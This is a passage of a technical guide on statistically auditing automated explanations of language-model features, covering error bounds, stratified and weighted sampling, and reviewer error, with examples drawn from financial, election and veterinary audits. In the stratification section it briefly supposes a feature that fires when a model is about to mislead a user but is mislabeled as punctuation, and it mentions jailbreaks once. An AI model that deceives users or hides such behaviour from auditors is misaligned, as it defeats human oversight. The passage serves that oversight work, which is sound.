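An auditor can learn much more from a separate bound on each listed kind of error than from the overall error rate. If 150 of the 2,995 reviewed explanations are wrong, the upper bound on the overall error rate is about 5.7%, but the bound for any listed kind that never appeared is still 0.2%. In a frame of a million explanations, though, 0.2% allows up to 2,000 errors of that kind. Reviewing 5% of the frame would lower that limit to about 120.

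M has to be the length of the full list, set before the review. If 17 of the 20 kinds turn up, M is still 20. Colombi and colleagues warn that using M = 3 for the three missing kinds makes the bound unreliable, because which three are missing depends on the sample.

They also prove that if the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no useful bound fixed before the sample can be valid in every case. For any bound the auditor chooses, there could be so many kinds slightly more common than that bound that the sample would almost certainly miss at least one. They instead offer bounds calculated from the sample's results.

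An auditor can also add "any other fault" to the list of fault kinds. If reviewers never use that category, the bound covers all the unlisted kinds combined. It still excludes any faulty explanation that reviewers would mistake for a correct one.

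## How much does stratified or weighted sampling help?

Sampling important explanations at a higher rate can tighten the guarantee for them about twentyfold with the same total number of reviews, but it weakens the guarantee for the others. It also requires a way to identify the important ones without relying on the explanations, which may be wrong.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the sampling frame into strata and draws a separate random sample from each. In weighted sampling, the auditor gives more important explanations a higher chance of selection.

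### A million features, 20,000 of them flagged

Suppose a sampling frame contains a million feature explanations, and 20,000 of the features are flagged as relevant to safety. Reviewers check 6,000 explanations and find no mistakes.

If the auditor drew the 6,000 from the whole frame, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 0.05%, or about 500 wrong explanations. Only about 120 of the reviewed explanations belong to flagged features. With no errors among those 120, the error rate for flagged features could still be as high as about 2.5%, or about 500 of the 20,000. The audit therefore can't rule out that every remaining mistake is among the flagged features, the group that matters most.

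The auditor could instead review 3,000 flagged features and 3,000 of the other 980,000. Each sample gives its own bound, which the auditor calculates at 97.5% confidence so that the chance of at least one being false is at most 5%. If the auditor finds no wrong explanations in a sample of 3,000, the bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/3000), or 0.123%. With no wrong explanations in either sample, there could still be about 25 in the flagged group and 1,204 in the rest, or about 1,230 in total.

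With the same number of reviews, stratifying lowers the bound for the flagged group from 500 to 25 but raises the bound for the whole frame from 500 to 1,230, because it shifts reviews to the flagged group from the rest of the frame.

Adding the two bounds makes the total look worse than it is, because it assumes the worst in both groups at once. If D₁ flagged and D₂ unflagged explanations are wrong, the chance that both samples are clean is about

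0.85^D₁ × 0.99694^D₂

because reviewers leave 85% of the flagged group and 99.694% of the rest unread. The most mistakes could escape if all of them were in the unflagged group, where about 980 would go unseen 5% of the time. The combined bound on the total is therefore 980. Election auditors use a more general version of this idea. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) describes how to test each stratum separately and then combine the independent results, including when the samples contain errors.

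An equal split is rarely the best one:

| Flagged reviews | Other reviews | Bound on flagged group | Bound on total, adding | Bound on total, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5,880 | 605 | 1,220 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 74 | 800 | 590 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 25 | 1,230 | 980 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 3,620 | 2,930 |

Moving the first 880 reviews to the flagged group cuts its bound from 605 to 74 and raises the combined total only from 500 to 590. After that, each further reduction in the flagged group's bound adds much more to the combined total. Reviewing 1,000 flagged items seems the best of these choices unless the flagged group is far more important than the rest.

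Using many strata weakens every bound, because the bounds must share a 5% total chance of error. Suppose an auditor spread 6,000 reviews equally over the 64 layers of a Qwen model and computed a separate bound for each layer. Each bound would rest on about 94 reviews and be allowed a 0.08% chance of being false. Even if the reviewers found no errors in a layer, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 7%. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) deals with a similar problem by merging neighboring categories, so that fewer of them share the allowed chance of error.

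### Estimating the overall error rate

With today's explainers, reviewers will usually find mistakes in every stratum. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each stratum's observed rate by its share of the frame:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …,  where Wⱼ = Nⱼ/N

Suppose 300 of the 3,000 flagged explanations are wrong (10%) and 150 of the 3,000 others are wrong (5%). The estimated overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.1%. Dividing the 450 mistakes by the 6,000 reviews would give 7.5%, which is too high because flagged explanations make up half of the sample but only 2% of the frame.

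The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ Wⱼ² × (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) × Sⱼ²/nⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of reviews in stratum j and Sⱼ² is close to pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). In this example the standard error, the typical size of the error from chance, is 0.39 percentage points. For a simple random sample of 6,000 it would be 0.28. The equal split made the overall estimate less precise, since half of the reviews went to a group that hardly affects it.

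Proportional allocation avoids this by giving each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the frame. Neyman allocation also considers how much the verdicts vary within each stratum. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) credits the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman with proving in 1934 that, for a fixed number of reviews, the best choice is

nⱼ proportional to Nⱼ × Sⱼ

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared random sampling with hand-picking a sample to resemble the whole. Two Italian statisticians had recently hand-picked 29 of 214 districts to represent the national census. Stratifying guarantees that the sample covers every group while keeping the choice within each group random, so the error formulas still apply.

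Neyman allocation helps most when the auditor can isolate a group with many mistakes. Suppose 40% of the explanations are wrong in one tenth of the frame and 1% are wrong in the rest. To estimate the overall error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 1,790 reviews with a simple random sample, 1,260 with proportional allocation and 740 with Neyman allocation, which puts 35% of the reviews in the high-error tenth. With error rates of 10% and 5%, as in the flagged example, proportional allocation would save only about 0.1% of the reviews.

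Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested these allocations on a different kind of output. They had the model GPT-5.5 answer multiple-choice questions and state how confident it was in each answer, then used the stated confidence to divide the answers into strata. Because they knew the right answers, they could simulate 5,000 audits for each plan and compare every estimate with the true accuracy of 80.54%. These were the typical errors (root mean square) with 200 human labels per audit:

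| Allocation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal number from each stratum | 4.56 points |
| Proportional | 2.46 points |
| Neyman, using the true accuracy in each stratum | 2.41 points |

The standard formula gives about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. Equal allocation was much less precise than that, because most answers fell into one or two strata but many of the labels went to the small strata. Proportional allocation was about as precise as a simple random sample of 250. Ideal allocation was barely more precise than proportional allocation, and no auditor could use it in practice, because it requires knowing each stratum's accuracy in advance.

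The model's stated confidence was often far from its real accuracy, but this didn't bias the estimates because answers were sampled at random within each stratum. Stratification helps as long as answers differ in quality between strata. The same is true of explanations, so a poor flag wastes reviews but doesn't bias the overall estimate.

Choi and colleagues approximate Neyman allocation by first reviewing a pilot sample of ten items from each stratum. They estimate each stratum's error rate as (mistakes + ½)/(reviews + 1), which keeps the estimate above zero even when there are no mistakes in the pilot, and use these rates to allocate the remaining reviews. The final estimate counts the mistakes in the pilot directly and uses the second sample only to estimate mistakes among the items outside the pilot. Pooling the two samples could bias the result, because the size of the second sample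 depends on the pilot results.

A pilot of ten reviews per stratum is too small to detect rare mistakes reliably. If 1% of the explanations in a stratum are wrong, its pilot will contain no mistakes about 90% of the time. When none of the pilots contain mistakes, every stratum gets the same estimated error rate, and the plan becomes nearly the same as proportional allocation.

Proportional allocation is the safer default because it can do very little harm. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that stratifying can make an estimate slightly worse when the strata don't differ in what is being measured. For strata of equal size, one extra review in each makes up for the loss.

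### When the flag comes from the explanation

The flagged example assumed that someone already knew which features were relevant to safety. The obvious way to find out is to read the explanations. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the explanations of 129,130 features, and it marked 11,470 as related to safety. They did this to choose training data, but an auditor could easily use the same kind of list to define strata.

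Such a list is circular for an audit because it depends on the explanations being audited, so it can miss the errors the audit most needs to find. Suppose a feature is active when the model is about to mislead a user, but the explainer has described it as "punctuation". The AI model that reads this description won't flag the feature. If the auditor splits 6,000 reviews equally between flagged and unflagged features, this feature has a 0.3% chance of review, compared with 0.6% in a simple random sample and 15% if its explanation had been right.

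If there are ten such features, all with harmless descriptions, the equal split has a 3% chance of including at least one, compared with 6% for a simple random sample. If all ten were in the flagged group, the equal split would have an 80% chance.

The bound of 25 therefore limits only the number of wrong explanations that mention a danger, most of which probably describe harmless features. The bound is useful to someone who plans to act on the alarming descriptions, but it gives no assurance about dangerous features with harmless descriptions, which are all in the group where reviewers read one explanation in 327.

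### Flags that don't depend on what the explanation says

An auditor can avoid the circularity by flagging features based on how they behave. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses this approach for a different task, selecting features that researchers can adjust to make a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). The method ignores the features' written descriptions because automated explanations are too limited. Many of the features it selected become less active during a jailbreak, and someone searching the descriptions for words about jailbreaks could easily miss them.

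One simple measure is where a feature is active. Li and colleagues compared the share of prompts that activate each feature in a collection of safety-related prompts, pₛ, with its share in a general collection, p_g:

score = ln(pₛ/(1 − pₛ)) − ln(p_g/(1 − p_g))

The score includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A feature that is active on 2% of the safety prompts and 0.1% of the general ones scores 3.0, regardless of its explanation. One of the highest-scoring features was explained as being about biological weapons, and one of the lowest-scoring was explained as punctuation.

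The resulting list includes some irrelevant features. For example, safety prompts often involve academic role-play, so a feature about academic roles also scored above zero. Features like this use up some of the auditor's reviews but don't invalidate any bound. A more serious problem is that the score depends on the texts. A feature that is active only when a model misleads someone late in a long task may never be active on a collection of short harmful requests.

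Another option is to rank features by how much they affect the model's output, measured by setting each feature to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts text. This seems close to what an auditor cares about, but Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the top of such a ranking can be unreliable. In some models, a few extremely large values dominate the activations, so nearly all of the variation lies along a single direction. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from its own arbitrary set of features, and removing any one of them can make the model's predictions much worse.

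In the affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An auditor who reviewed the top of this ranking would mostly be checking explanations of features that arose by chance in one training run. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding the features aligned with that direction from the ranking had the same effect without retraining, so an auditor should do at least that.

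The auditor could also collect descriptions of every feature from several explainers and flag the features on which they disagree. At the price Paulo and colleagues reported, three sets of explanations for a million features would cost about $600. *DECODE* measures agreement among three explainers by splitting their explanations into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. A phrase counts fully if all three explainers produced something like it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. If one explainer described the misleading feature as punctuation and the others described it as reassuring the user, the feature would get a low score and go into the heavily sampled stratum.

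Disagreement between explainers is a good way to detect careless or random mistakes, but explainers can share a bias, as *DECODE* acknowledges. If all three see the same examples, and the feature is active on punctuation in each one, they will probably all write "punctuation". An auditor should therefore give each explainer a different set of examples, drawn from different texts.

Each of these measures misses some features that another might catch, so it makes sense to flag a feature if any of them marks it. This makes the flagged group larger and its bound weaker. With 100,000 flagged features instead of 20,000, a clean sample of 3,000 would be consistent with up to about 123 wrong explanations instead of 25. That is a reasonable trade-off if the extra 80,000 include dangerous features that would otherwise have had a 0.3% chance of review.

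### Sampling in proportion to weight

Stratified sampling treats a feature just above a cut-off very differently from one just below it. Financial auditors often avoid cut-offs by sampling in proportion to value. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Research Council, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed what is apparently the original version of this method with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, and presented it to statisticians in 1963.

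The method is called monetary-unit sampling because the auditor draws dollars instead of records. The auditor lines up all the dollars in the accounts, starts at a random point, picks dollars at equal intervals and checks the record each one belongs to. In the report's example, five records have values of $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100, so a random dollar belongs to the $800 record 40% of the time. Auditors call the misstated share of a record's value its taint. The taints here are 10%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100%, in the same order. The average taint per dollar is 14%, which equals the misstated share of the $2,000 total.

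An auditor of explanations could replace dollars with a weight for each component, such as its measured effect on the output. A bound of 1% would then mean that components with wrong explanations account for at most 1% of the total weight. Many explanations could still be wrong if most of the wrong ones belong to components with little weight.

Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, give the formula for the Stringer bound, which auditors widely use with such samples. With the taints ordered from largest to smallest, it is

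total value × (u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + …)

where uᵢ is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for i errors. If the sample has no errors, only u₀ remains, and the bound is the same as for any clean sample.

Taints are useful for NLA texts because a text can be partly wrong. Suppose that in 300 draws, one text is entirely wrong and another has a quarter of its claims wrong. The ordinary bounds for zero, one and two errors are 0.99%, 1.57% and 2.08%. The Stringer bound multiplies each increase by the matching taint, which gives 0.99 + 0.58 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.25, or about 1.7%. Counting both texts as entirely wrong would give 2.08%.

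Studies have repeatedly found that the Stringer bound holds at least as often as its stated confidence level. But it is usually much higher than the real error, so auditors who rely on it may reject acceptable accounts. Berger and colleagues propose a tighter bound, but calculating it requires at least one error in the sample.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed a method that lets the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. For each possible value of the misstated share, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and makes a series of bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor rules out each value whose gambler reaches $20, and stops when the remaining values are close enough together.

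In their simulations, sampling transactions in proportion to their value narrowed the estimated range for the misstated share faster than sampling them all with equal probability, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. With equal-probability sampling, the basic method required checking every transaction to narrow that range to five percentage points.

The method can also use an AI system's guess about how wrong each transaction is. If the guesses are known to be accurate, the auditor can sample in proportion to value times guessed error. Otherwise, it is safer to sample by value and use the guesses only to correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set, for example when the sampled transactions have higher guessed errors than average. Earlier draws are used to estimate how much to rely on the guesses. The 95% guarantee holds even if the guesses are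 worthless, so an auditor could use automated scores of explanations in the same way without knowing how accurate they are.

### Components with almost no weight

If a component holds a share w of the total weight, the chance that n independent draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) uses the same relation, solved for the number of draws. These are the chances for 6,000 draws from a million components:

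| Weight of the component | Chance of review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times the average | 99.8% |
| 100 times the average | 45% |
| Average | 0.6% |
| One hundredth of the average | 0.006% |
| Zero | 0% |

6,000 draws have a 95% chance of including a given misexplained component only if its weight is at least about 500 times the average. Reviewing every component well above that level is simpler than sampling them. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) similarly recommends checking every extremely large claim and treating these separately.

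A dangerous component could easily have zero weight. Suppose it is active only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and the texts used to measure the weights don't contain that phrase. Its measured effect would be zero, so weighted sampling would never select it. The stratum for features with a large measured effect would also leave it out.

Weighted sampling is safer for financial records than for model components. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that financial auditors use an account's reported dollar value as an upper limit on its error. If a recorded $100 payment never arrived, the accounts are overstated by at most $100. But a component's effect on ordinary text doesn't limit its effect when an unusual input activates it.

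Financial auditors face a similar problem with records valued at zero, which might hide a debt that nobody entered. Monetary-unit sampling can't select these records, so *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* advises examining them separately. For explanations, the separate group could be very large. If 15% of features were inactive, as Paulo and colleagues found in one dictionary, the group would hold 150,000 of a million features.

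The auditor could draw half of the sample by weight and the other half as a simple random sample of the whole frame. With 3,000 draws of each kind, every component would have at least a 0.3% chance of review, the same chance that the feature wrongly explained as "punctuation" had in the equal split. The auditor would still probably miss a single dangerous component.

Even if the sample includes an inactive component, a reviewer cannot check its explanation until someone finds a text that activates it. If the explainer had no such text either, the explanation is a guess, and the auditor should count it as wrong unless the written standard excludes inactive components from the sampling frame. Running the model on more varied texts, including attempts to provoke dangerous behavior, would activate some of these components, which would give them a sampling weight and let reviewers check their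 explanations.

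## What happens to the bound when reviewers make mistakes?

If reviewers miss half of the wrong explanations they read, the auditor needs twice as many reviews for the same guarantee. If reviewers sometimes reject correct explanations, a sample large enough to be useful will almost always contain at least one rejection. An auditor can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes and allow for it, and can remove most false alarms by re-examining every rejected explanation. Neither step helps when the fault isn't visible in the evidence reviewers see.

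### Missed mistakes

Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reviewer marks a wrong explanation as wrong. Suppose for now that reviewers never reject a correct one. If a share p of the explanations is wrong, each draw leads to a rejection with probability ps, and the chance of a clean sample is (1 − ps)ⁿ. A clean sample therefore limits ps, and the auditor has to divide the perfect-reviewer bound by s:

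upper bound on p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

The required sample grows by a factor of about 1/s.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.24% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |
| 1% | 99% | about 30,000 |

Rare errors also become harder to find. If ten of a million explanations are wrong, perfect reviewers who check a random 5% have a 40% chance of catching at least one. If reviewers recognize a wrong explanation only half the time (a sensitivity of 50%), the chance falls to 22%. Even if they read all million, each wrong explanation would still have a 50% chance of passing.

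Vets face the same problem when they need to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. Absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, and no such test exists (reviewed in Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). Vets instead design surveys to detect the disease if it is at least as common as a chosen "design prevalence", which corresponds to an auditor's tolerated error rate.

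*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a survey designed to detect a cattle disease with 95% confidence if at least 3.5% of herds are infected, using a blood test that detects 80% of infections. The survey requires 106 herds, compared with 85 for a perfect test. The 80% figure was uncertain. An early field study in Bulgaria had found 59%, and later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75–80%. If 59% were right, the survey would need 144 herds, and finding no positive tests in 106 herds would rule out only infection rates above 4.7%.

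Some tests are much worse. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology of Johne's disease*, which examined an infection of dairy cows, relied on a milk test with a sensitivity of 52%. To rule out an infection rate of 10% in a very large herd at 95% confidence, a vet would need 57 clean results from this test, compared with 29 from a perfect one. The researchers excluded herds that had no positive results but too few tested cows, and an auditor should likewise treat a small clean sample as no result.

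### False alarms

The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a reviewer marks a correct explanation as wrong. Even a low rate makes a plan unworkable if it requires every reviewed explanation to be marked correct. If f is 1%, a frame with no wrong explanations passes the 299-review plan only 5% of the time, and more reviews lower that chance further. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* describes the same effect in herds, where a healthy herd is less likely to test clean as vets sample more of its animals.

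Suppose 1% of explanations are wrong and reviewers misjudge 13% of both correct and wrong explanations. Out of 1,000 explanations, ten are wrong, and reviewers catch about nine. They also reject about 129 of the 990 correct ones. They therefore mark about 14% of the explanations as wrong, and only 6% of those really are. Even a frame with no wrong explanations would have no realistic chance of passing a plan that fails if reviewers mark any sampled explanation as wrong.

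Such a plan needs a second opinion on each positive result. Meletis and colleagues explain that disease surveys usually assume a false alarm rate of zero because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or refute it. The lumpy skin disease plan includes this step, even though its test gives a false alarm for only 0.3% of healthy animals. Testing just one healthy animal from each of the 106 herds would still give a 27% chance of at least one false alarm.

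A second reviewer who is no better than the first won't solve the problem. If the second reviewer has the same 13% error rate and rereads the 137 rejected explanations, about 24 stay rejected, and only eight of those are wrong. The second reviewer also accepts one wrong explanation that the first had caught, which lowers the overall sensitivity from 87% to 76%.

The follow-up has to bring in more evidence, because a second vote doesn't settle whether an explanation is wrong. For example, a reviewer who doubts the explanation "words describing round or circular shapes" can search for a text in which the feature is active on "round" in the sense of a round of a competition. Such a text would settle the question under the written standard. In a sample of 300, about 41 explanations would need a follow-up, which would take roughly a week at an hour each. If the follow-up is always right, the auditor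 can go back to a plan that allows no mistakes, but with 343 reviews instead of 299 to allow for the 87% sensitivity. The developers shouldn't do the follow-up, since they have a reason to clear wrong explanations.

Another option is to skip the follow-up and raise the acceptance number to allow for false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* does this for pork tapeworm. Fewer than 15 of 500 people must test positive to support a claim that fewer than 1% are infected. For a pig test that gives fewer false alarms, the limit is fewer than eight. The paper warns that investigators who assume too many false alarms will dismiss real cases and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

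This approach suits tests with few false alarms but works badly when the false-alarm rate, f, is 13%. At that rate, an auditor would need about 22,900 reviews to distinguish a frame with a 1% error rate from a perfect one, with a 5% risk of error each way. The auditor would also have to know f almost exactly. If f were 12% and the auditor assumed 13%, a frame with 1.3% of its explanations wrong would look perfect.

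With only 300 reviews, the results would fit both a perfect frame and a bad one. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* addresses this problem by calculating how well test results fit an infected population and a healthy one, allowing for the population's size and the test's errors. If the results fit both, the evidence is insufficient.

### Correcting an estimated error rate

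With today's explainers, an auditor will more often be estimating the error rate than trying to show that it is close to zero. The expected share of explanations that reviewers mark as wrong is

r = ps + (1 − p)f

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. Solving the equation for p gives

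p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, r is 13.74%, so the corrected rate is 0.74/74, or 1%, as it should be.

In a real sample, chance can make the corrected estimate unreliable. Reviewers of 300 explanations would mark about 41 as wrong on average, but 35 or 47 would not be unusual. The corrected estimate is −1.8% for 35 and 3.6% for 47. Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* treats a negative result as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. In this example the assumed rates are exactly right, yet chance alone would produce a negative estimate about a third of the time.

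Choi and colleagues show that if the auditor knows s and f exactly, the variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of r divided by (s − f)². In this example, that makes it 1.8 times as large as the variance of r. False alarms also make r vary more. At a true error rate of 5%, estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,800 reviews, compared with 1,800 if reviewers made no mistakes.

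In practice the auditor has to estimate s and f from explanations whose correctness is already known. Adapted to error rates, Choi and colleagues' formula is

Var(p̂) ≈ [Var(r̂) + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where m₁ is the number of known wrong explanations and m₀ the number of known correct ones. A larger audit shrinks only the first term. With 100 known explanations of each kind and a true error rate of 5%, uncertainty about s adds a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, but uncertainty about f adds 4.3. Getting the second figure down to half a point would take about 7,500 explanations that someone had already proved correct.

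Removing false alarms therefore takes much less work than correcting for them. If follow-up brings f to zero, the estimate is r/s, and achieving a margin of one percentage point takes about 2,100 reviews and 350 follow-ups.

### Judging an explanation from a few examples

Sensitivity depends on the texts a reviewer sees as well as on the reviewer. A feature may be active on thousands of texts, and a reviewer sees perhaps ten. If a share q of the texts contradicts the explanation, the chance that k randomly chosen texts include at least one contradiction is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 10%, ten texts give a 65% chance, and 29 texts give 95%. For q = 1%, ten texts give only a 10% chance. Even a perfectly careful reviewer can't do better than these figures, because each verdict is based only on the sampled texts.

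In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how to make this inner sample cheap and reliable. They worked with neurons in two image-recognition models and judged each explanation by the correlation, over 50,000 images, between the neuron's activity and the presence of the concept named in the explanation. To judge whether the concept was present, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 images and selected those that fit. Labeling all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600.

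Most concepts are rare, so a random selection of images would contain few examples. The researchers used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for it. The ideal probability of drawing image x is

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

where ā(x) is the neuron's activity and c̄(x) the concept label, each measured relative to its average. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so SigLIP, an AI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, supplies guesses. One fifth of the draws ignore the guesses and treat all images equally, which gives every image some chance of selection. Each result then gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), its probability under equal sampling divided by its actual probability, so bad guesses cost precision but don't bias the result. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The gain was largest for concepts that SigLIP recognized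 well, and almost disappeared where its guesses were close to random.

The workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, workers with that error rate would correctly select about 39 of the 50 and wrongly select about 11,500 others. Taking a majority vote among several workers helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. The researchers' alternative applies Bayes' rule:

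P(present | ratings) = P(ratings | present) × P(present) / P(ratings)

Suppose an image has a 5% chance of containing the concept before anyone rates it. If two of three workers select the image, the probability rises only to 15%, and if all three do, it rises to 66%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases. The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. Pooling ratings this way cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

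Oikarinen and colleagues report that the two methods together cut the cost about fortyfold. A study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000, with 180 images per pair and three workers per image. The best explanation method, which was also the only one designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activity, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2.

At $2.16 per explanation, a sample of 3,000 would cost about $6,500. Language model features would cost more because texts take longer to judge than images. The auditor also has to choose a cut-off to turn the method's score into a verdict. The researchers expected their estimated correlations to be off by 20–25% even after pooling, so explanations near the cut-off will often get the wrong verdict. Better reviewers would help. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the crowd workers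 scored 0.40 in a validation test, while three of the researchers scored 0.77.

### Mistakes that every reviewer misses

Pooling reviewers' verdicts works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If they all see the same misleading examples, they will probably reach the same wrong verdict.

Wrong explanations usually pass review because reviewers see the same strongest examples as the explainer, and nothing in those examples contradicts an explanation that is too narrow. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* found that labels based on extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss valuable information about how a component behaves at other activation levels. Explanations that are too broad also pass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking people whether the strongest examples fit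 an explanation measures only recall, the share of active cases that the explanation covers, so "any text" would get a perfect score.

The GPT-2 neuron explained as "year 2000 and 2001" was active only on "2000", but a reviewer who saw ten snippets may have had only about a 0.5% chance of finding the fault. At that detection rate, ruling out a 1% rate of such errors would take about 60,000 reviews that found no fault. A reviewer who checked the neuron on one sentence containing "2001" would probably find the fault at once.

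When reviewers' sensitivity s is zero for some kind of error, no sample is large enough to detect it, and an average sensitivity can hide this. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of nine kinds of error and none of a tenth, and all ten kinds are equally common in the set used to test them. Their average sensitivity is 85.5%, so the auditor corrects the bound for 300 clean reviews from 0.99% to 1.2%. But if the tenth kind affected half the explanations in the sampling frame and no other errors were present, reviewers would still find no errors in the sample.

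The best remedy is to give reviewers different evidence from what the explainer saw. EleutherAI tests explanations on texts from every tenth of a feature's activation range, plus twenty random texts where the feature is inactive. The weaker examples expose explanations that are too narrow, and the inactive ones expose some that are too broad. But random inactive texts are a weak test of a specific claim, such as one about 2001, because hardly any would mention 2001. Reviewers also need texts that fit the explanation, whether or not the feature is active on them. An auditor can find these by searching a large collection or by asking an AI system to write them, as Huang and colleagues did.

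A fluently worded explanation may also sway reviewers, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. One safeguard is to have them describe the feature from the texts before they read the explanation. Jin and colleagues had annotators write their own explanations this way, though for a different purpose.

### Planting known errors

An auditor can measure the reviewers' sensitivity, s, by mixing explanations known to be wrong into the sample without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch all of them, 14 planted errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that s is at least 80%, 29 are enough for 90%, and 59 are enough for 95%. If they catch 87 of 100, s is at least 80% with the same confidence.

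The bound on the error rate then depends on two samples, so the 5% risk is split between them, giving each estimate 97.5% confidence. If 300 reviews find no errors and reviewers catch 87 of 100 planted errors, the rate of errors they detect is at most 1.22% and s is at least 78.8%. Dividing 1.22% by 78.8% bounds the true error rate at about 1.6%, compared with 0.99% for perfect reviewers. The 100 extra reviews are reasonable because they replace an assumption about reviewer accuracy with a measurement.

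Planted errors have to resemble real ones. The easiest way to make them is to swap the explanations of two unrelated features, but almost anyone would notice a description of round shapes on a feature for Korean names. Catching such errors is little evidence that reviewers will catch subtle ones. It is better to use real mistakes confirmed in earlier audits, and correct explanations that someone has made slightly too narrow or too broad. The auditor should report sensitivity separately for each kind of error. Showing that sensitivity is at least 95% for each of five kinds takes 295 planted errors, or 59 per kind, even if reviewers catch every one.

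Planting too many errors could distort the result, because reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder than they would when errors are rare. A more basic limit is that an auditor can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

### Double review and hidden scores

Having two people independently read each explanation, and following up if either rejects it, raises the sensitivity from s to s(2 − s), for example from 87% to 98%. This shrinks the required sample by a factor of 2 − s, which is always less than two, but doubles the readings per explanation, so the total number of readings increases. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 608 readings with double review and 343 with single review of a larger sample. For an auditor who knows s and only wants a bound, single review is the better choice.

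Double review is more useful for estimating s when planted errors aren't available. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 confirmed mistakes, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 30 of the first's 40, which suggests a sensitivity of 75%, and the first caught 30 of the second's 36, or 83%. These estimates assume that the reviewers miss mistakes independently. If the sample contained another 50 mistakes that neither could see, the lists would be the same, but the true sensitivities would be around 40%. Giving the reviewers different texts makes such shared misses less likely.

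Reviewers shouldn't see an explanation's automated score, since a high score could persuade them to pass it after a quick look. An auditor can test whether this matters by showing the scores to a random half of the reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. The auditor would need about 200 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Most auditors can skip the experiment and just hide the scores, which takes no extra effort.

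## Can automated scores reduce the number of human reviews?

Automated scores can reduce the number of human reviews, but the reduction depends on how the auditor uses them. Suppose 1% of the explanations are wrong and the scorer is fairly good. Using its scores to correct the result of an ordinary random sample reduces the number of reviews by about 5%, while using them to choose which explanations people read can reduce it by about half. Both methods still need people to review a random sample, because the scores alone can give a badly wrong estimate of how many explanations are correct.

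### How scorers grade an explanation

A scorer is an AI system that grades explanations. The usual methods test whether it can predict, from the explanation alone, when the feature is active.

In simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and a text, then predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. OpenAI's researchers scored their explanations of GPT-2 neurons this way.

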